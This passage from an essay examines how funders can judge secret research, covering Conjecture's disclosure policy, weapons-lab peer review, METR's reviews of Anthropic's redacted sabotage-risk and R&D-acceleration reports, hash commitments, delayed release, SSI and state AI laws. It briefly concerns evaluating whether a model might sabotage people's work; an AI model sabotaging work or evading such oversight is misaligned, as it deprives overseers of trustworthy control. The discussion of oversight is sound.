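Conjecture classes each of its projects as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. A private project may be shared with a whole group, such as everyone at Conjecture and Redwood Research, and a public one with anyone. Each secret or private project has an access document that records who knows about it. The company's chief executive is the sole coordinator and has access to everything.

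The policy makes it easier to start a secret project than to publish research. Any employee can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. To make a private project public, everyone on it must agree, as must a strong majority of a group of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and named Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and the independent researcher John Wentworth as examples of people it might ask.

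Unlike a funder's trusted reviewer, Conjecture's outsiders decide whether a finding is safe to publish, not whether it is good. They see a project only when its members want to publish it, so no outsider has to look at a secret project that is making no progress or was never dangerous. Their review therefore guards against careless publication, but it doesn't protect funders from unnecessary secrecy.

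One reader complained that the policy describes a procedure but gives little help in deciding which ideas are dangerous. The policy does list five examples, including code that trains neural networks faster and the mere fact that Conjecture is interested in a known technique for faster training. For more abstract ideas like MIRI's, though, the coordinator and the project leader have to rely on their own judgment.

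Funders could still use parts of Conjecture's nondisclosure policy. An auditor could confirm that the projects exist by counting the access documents and checking their dates, without reading any research. Conjecture also published the policy partly to make itself accountable, and it reviews the policy with its whole staff every quarter. But it asks employees to share secrets by talking and to avoid writing them down where possible, which prevents leaks and also leaves a later reviewer with less to read.

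### The weapons laboratories

The United States has run a much larger system for reviewing secret research since the 1940s. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how American scientists accepted secrecy during the Cold War out of pragmatism and patriotism, and how the national laboratories built a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. A physicist with a secret result could present it to other people with security clearance, who could point out errors.

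*The National Labs* (Hoddeson, 2004) reviews Westwick's later book about six of these laboratories between 1947 and 1974. Two of the six, Los Alamos and Livermore, designed nuclear weapons, and the government had opened Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Each laboratory therefore employed people who understood the other's secret work and would have wanted to find mistakes in it. The government decided who got clearance, so neither laboratory could pick only friendly reviewers.

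Rival review worked less well when the results had to reach the people in charge. In *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath*, Hoke recounts that Livermore tested Excalibur, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, underground in December 1983. Its supporters hoped it would shoot down missiles. Edward Teller, Livermore's most famous physicist, sent the president's science adviser a glowing letter about it. The head of Livermore's weapons program thought the letter was misleading, but the laboratory's director would not let him send a correction. Physicists at Los Alamos and elsewhere then argued that the measuring instruments had probably made the beam look brighter than it was.

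So the closed community did find the likely error, which a single secretive laboratory might have missed or kept to itself. But the government heard the enthusiastic version first, because a laboratory's director controlled what its staff could tell the funder. A trusted reviewer should report directly to the funder, and the group under review should not be able to hold the report back.

The atomic energy program also had scientists who judged whether secrecy was necessary. According to Manley's *Secret science* (1950), they decided between security and scientific progress when other researchers wanted to publish. Manley wrote partly for researchers who had waited helplessly while others reviewed their papers. MIRI left such decisions mainly to the researchers who had made the finding.

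The system was hard on its scientists. Many at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, said that secret projects had cut them off from mainstream research and that they regretted not having advanced their own disciplines. The system also needed thousands of people with clearances and one government to fund both rival laboratories. In 2018 MIRI had no secretive rival working on the same problems. Two small nonprofits could still read each other's unpublished work, which would be a cheaper version of this system. If they shared friends and funders, though, they would probably criticize each other less harshly than Livermore and Los Alamos did.

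### An evaluator inside an AI company

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has acted as a trusted reviewer for large AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. The draft included the passages that Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and asked for more information on over two dozen points.

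Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR published a review of each version. METR (2026) recommended that readers use its review of the original. This is good practice because readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed by changing the report. METR also softened or dropped some criticisms because of what Anthropic told it privately, and readers mostly have to trust METR about those.

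METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions as well as its report. It considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's own disagreements with Anthropic. Anthropic said that four of the five cuts protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It thought that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm and that the public would learn little more about the risk from them, but that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. A funder could have someone ask the same four questions about an unpublished theorem.

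The two organizations had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive details from METR's review. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so, and it disclosed that it had reworded one minor point. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review completely, but it had let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had failed to appear. METR wanted to get rid of such vetoes in future.

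METR published a smaller review of another risk report in October, and Anthropic kept the veto over it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) could draw only on the company's internal report. They stated that Anthropic cut nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its publication review.

Between August and October 2026, METR had much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

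Part of the work was to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report from August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. People who read only the public report would not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

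In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. METR could say this with authority only because it had read the private version of the report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how much outsiders still can't see. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is close to the reason MIRI gave in 2018. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted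 evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

Readers of this assessment are in a similar position to MIRI's small donors in 2017, who knew that an anonymous expert liked logical induction. But these readers know who the reviewers are, how long the reviewers spent, and what kinds of evidence are missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a shorter statement of this sort. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, and METR wrote that, except where noted otherwise, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. A group reveals almost nothing by allowing such a statement.

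A company can still influence the result without editing the review, because it decides which documents to hand over and its staff know that their employer arranged the interview. The reviewer also has a reason to soften its criticism, since the company can refuse it access next year. Refusing METR now would look bad for a large AI company, but few people would notice if a small nonprofit stopped inviting reviewers.

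### Sealing a document with a hash

A group can prove when it wrote something down without letting any outsider read it. This requires a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. With SHA-256, a standard function, the text "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a 64-character hash that begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a period at the end gives a hash that begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long text from its hash, or to write two texts with the same hash.

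Suppose that a research group finishes a 12-page note in March 2019 and decides that it is too dangerous to publish.

1. The group adds a long random number to the end of the note and saves the file.
2. It computes the file's hash and posts the 64 characters on a public forum on March 15, 2019.
3. It stores an exact copy of the file, because changing even one comma would change the hash.
4. In 2024 it decides that the idea is now safe and publishes the file.
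5. Anyone can compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the forum post.

If the hashes match, the note existed by March 15, 2019. The evidence for this is the date of the post, since the group could have typed any date in the note itself. The random number stops people from guessing what the note says. Without it, if a sealed document said only "yes" or "no", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched.

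The match does not show that the note was good, or even that somebody worked hard on it. In 2026 a language model can write 12 plausible pages very quickly, so a sealed file is weaker evidence of effort than it was in 2018. Once the group opens the file, specialists can judge the contents, and the group can get credit for an idea that others have since found. Until then, donors know only that some file exists and can't tell whether it had to be secret.

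A group can cheat by sealing many files and opening only the ones that make it look good. For example, it could seal all 32 possible sets of answers to five yes-or-no questions about the future in separate files, then open only the one that proves correct. To prevent this, donors can ask the group to seal everything together once a quarter. The group hashes each document, puts the hashes in a numbered list, and publishes the hash of the list. When it opens a document, it also publishes the list, so readers can see how many others it has left sealed.

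MIRI could have used this for forecasts like those it had published about its open research. In 2018 it could have sealed a list of the short-term feats it thought would indicate progress in the 2017 program, and opened the list in 2020, when the program was ending. Donors would then have known how many of the feats MIRI had achieved, and that it had not changed its criteria along the way. If Soares had sealed his solution to the tiling agents problem, he could still prove that he had written one down in 2018.

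Cryptographers have had a stronger tool for mathematical results since the 1980s, the zero-knowledge proof. It lets a researcher convince others that he has a valid proof of a theorem without revealing the proof, which would settle whether a secret result was correct. However, he has to publish the theorem itself, which may be the dangerous part, and write his proof so that a computer can check it. Most of what MIRI calls deconfusion doesn't consist of theorems, and donors can't use cryptography to find out whether a theorem is important.

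### Release after a fixed delay

Sealed documents help donors only if somebody eventually opens them, so a group could promise to publish everything after a certain time. That promise would also make the group reconsider old secrets. One writer on institutional secrecy has speculated that organizations stay secretive for too long because the benefits come quickly and are easy to see, while the harm builds slowly and is hard to spot from inside. Larks thought that MIRI might have forgotten the work it had withheld in 2010.

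The right delay is hard to choose. With a one-year delay, MIRI would have published its 2018 work by the end of 2019, shortly before Open Philanthropy recommended its largest grant to MIRI. With a three-year delay, the same work would have come out at the end of 2021, a year after MIRI gave up on the program's main line. The shorter delay is clearly better for a donor. But Soares was worried about ideas that might follow five or ten years after an insight, and a one-year delay would barely slow those.

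After the release, outsiders can check whether the group did the work, whether it was good, and usually whether it was dangerous. When they judge the danger, they have hindsight, so they should be fair about what the researchers could have known at the time.

Since 1995, a US government rule has made historically valuable secrets public automatically after 25 years, but agencies can exempt some of them, and the rule does not cover nuclear weapons designs. These exceptions are sensible, but an AI safety group under a similar rule could claim exceptions to hide its failures. A funder could require the group to have an outsider read each document it wants to exempt, and to publish the number of exemptions.

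Checking old secrets can be an enormous job for a government. In *Removing Knowledge*, Galison puts the historically valuable documents that were at least 25 years old at about 1.6 billion pages alone. A nonprofit with a few dozen researchers would have far less to check. Its main problem would be the one Kwa's team had, which was working out which of its safe ideas reveal somebody else's dangerous ones.

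### Paying for results, and Safe Superintelligence Inc.

A funder can avoid most of these difficulties by paying only for finished work. Larks planned to do this for individual researchers in 2018. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace had already tried a version in 2015, when they bought credit for useful completed projects. They learned that they should also accept people who had done only part of a project.

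This works badly for expensive research that will probably fail. If a project costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of success, the group needs a payment of $10 million to break even on average. If the payment arrives five years later and the lender wants a 10% annual return, the group needs about $16 million. A small nonprofit would have trouble finding a lender for the initial $1 million.

The funder could instead reward a good result with money for whatever the researchers want to do next, including secret work. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was partly like this, since it came after the logical induction paper. One donor who discussed the idea online worried that he would feel duped if he funded someone to work freely and that person then produced little. Paying for results also rewards researchers for publishing findings that should stay secret. A trusted reviewer could approve payments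 for such findings without publication, but then the funder is relying on a reviewer again.

Investors in Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), by contrast, paid before seeing any public results. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who has since left. They wanted to build a safe superintelligence without the distraction of selling products along the way. By July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion and was valued at $32 billion, but had released no notable models or papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It had raised more than 900 times what MIRI spent in 2020.

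The chipmaker Nvidia also invested that month. NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had first obtained "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". It thus acted as a trusted reviewer, and a reviewer who invests billions after reading the work is more convincing than one who only writes a favorable review.

But Nvidia also sells chips, and SSI will use many of them. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the investment at about $5 billion and suggested that Nvidia would probably get it back through chip sales. If so, Nvidia risked much less than that amount, and its opinion of the research is weaker evidence. Unlike a charitable donor, Nvidia needed to know whether SSI might succeed commercially, and it can be right about that even if the research does nothing for safety. It described SSI's aim as a powerful and "robustly aligned" AI but gave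 no evidence of progress on alignment in particular. It also had no reason to ask whether the secrecy was necessary, since an investor benefits when competitors know nothing about the research.

SSI's investors own part of the company and expect to find out what its research is worth when it sells something, a test that MIRI's donors never had. Globes reported in August 2026 that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for signs of a product, and that one had said SSI would launch its first model within days. No launch seems to have followed by early December. But even investors who have agreed to a long wait can ask for a launch date, and secret theoretical research gives its donors no comparable milestone.

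### What the law requires

Some American states now impose checks on large AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes them publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Its whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. The largest companies must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. A company may redact the documents it has to publish, but it must explain why as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check what it had cut.

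California does not require audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. METR has to negotiate for access, and a company can refuse. A company covered by the Illinois law has to be audited, though it might look for a lenient auditor.

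These laws deal with danger to the public. A whistleblower can reveal that a company is hiding a serious risk, but an employee who thinks a secret research program is making no progress has nothing to report. A funder is also unlikely to learn from a safety audit whether the research is good. The laws could help most in judging whether a company's secrecy is justified, since employees and auditors may see that it is hiding something the public ought to know.

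The main duties in California's law would not apply to MIRI. They cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and MIRI has never come close to either threshold. They probably don't apply to SSI either, despite its valuation, because it has sold nothing. Other California law protects employees of any organization, including a nonprofit, who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but it would not protect an employee who reports only that research is slow, since slow research is legal.

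### What a small nonprofit could afford

A small nonprofit will therefore face these checks only if it volunteers or a funder insists. Money is not the main obstacle. Anyone can compute a hash for free. Two reviewers spending 100 hours each on the 2017 program, as Dewey did on MIRI's agenda in 2016, would have cost $40,000 at $200 an hour. That is about 0.5% of Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant in 2020. A study as long as METR's at Anthropic would have cost about $220,000 at the same rate, or 3% of what MIRI spent in 2020.

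The staff's time would have been a larger burden, because Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found even MIRI's finished papers hard to follow, and private notes are usually harder. If three MIRI researchers had each needed a month to explain the program, that would have been a real loss for a group in a hurry, but MIRI had already let one researcher spend half his time on recruitment and outreach.

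MIRI would also have had to show its unpublished research to an outsider, as it did in 2016 when it confidentially presented logical induction. By 2020 Open Philanthropy provided most of MIRI's income and was in a strong position to ask for another confidential presentation, but it has never said publicly whether it did.
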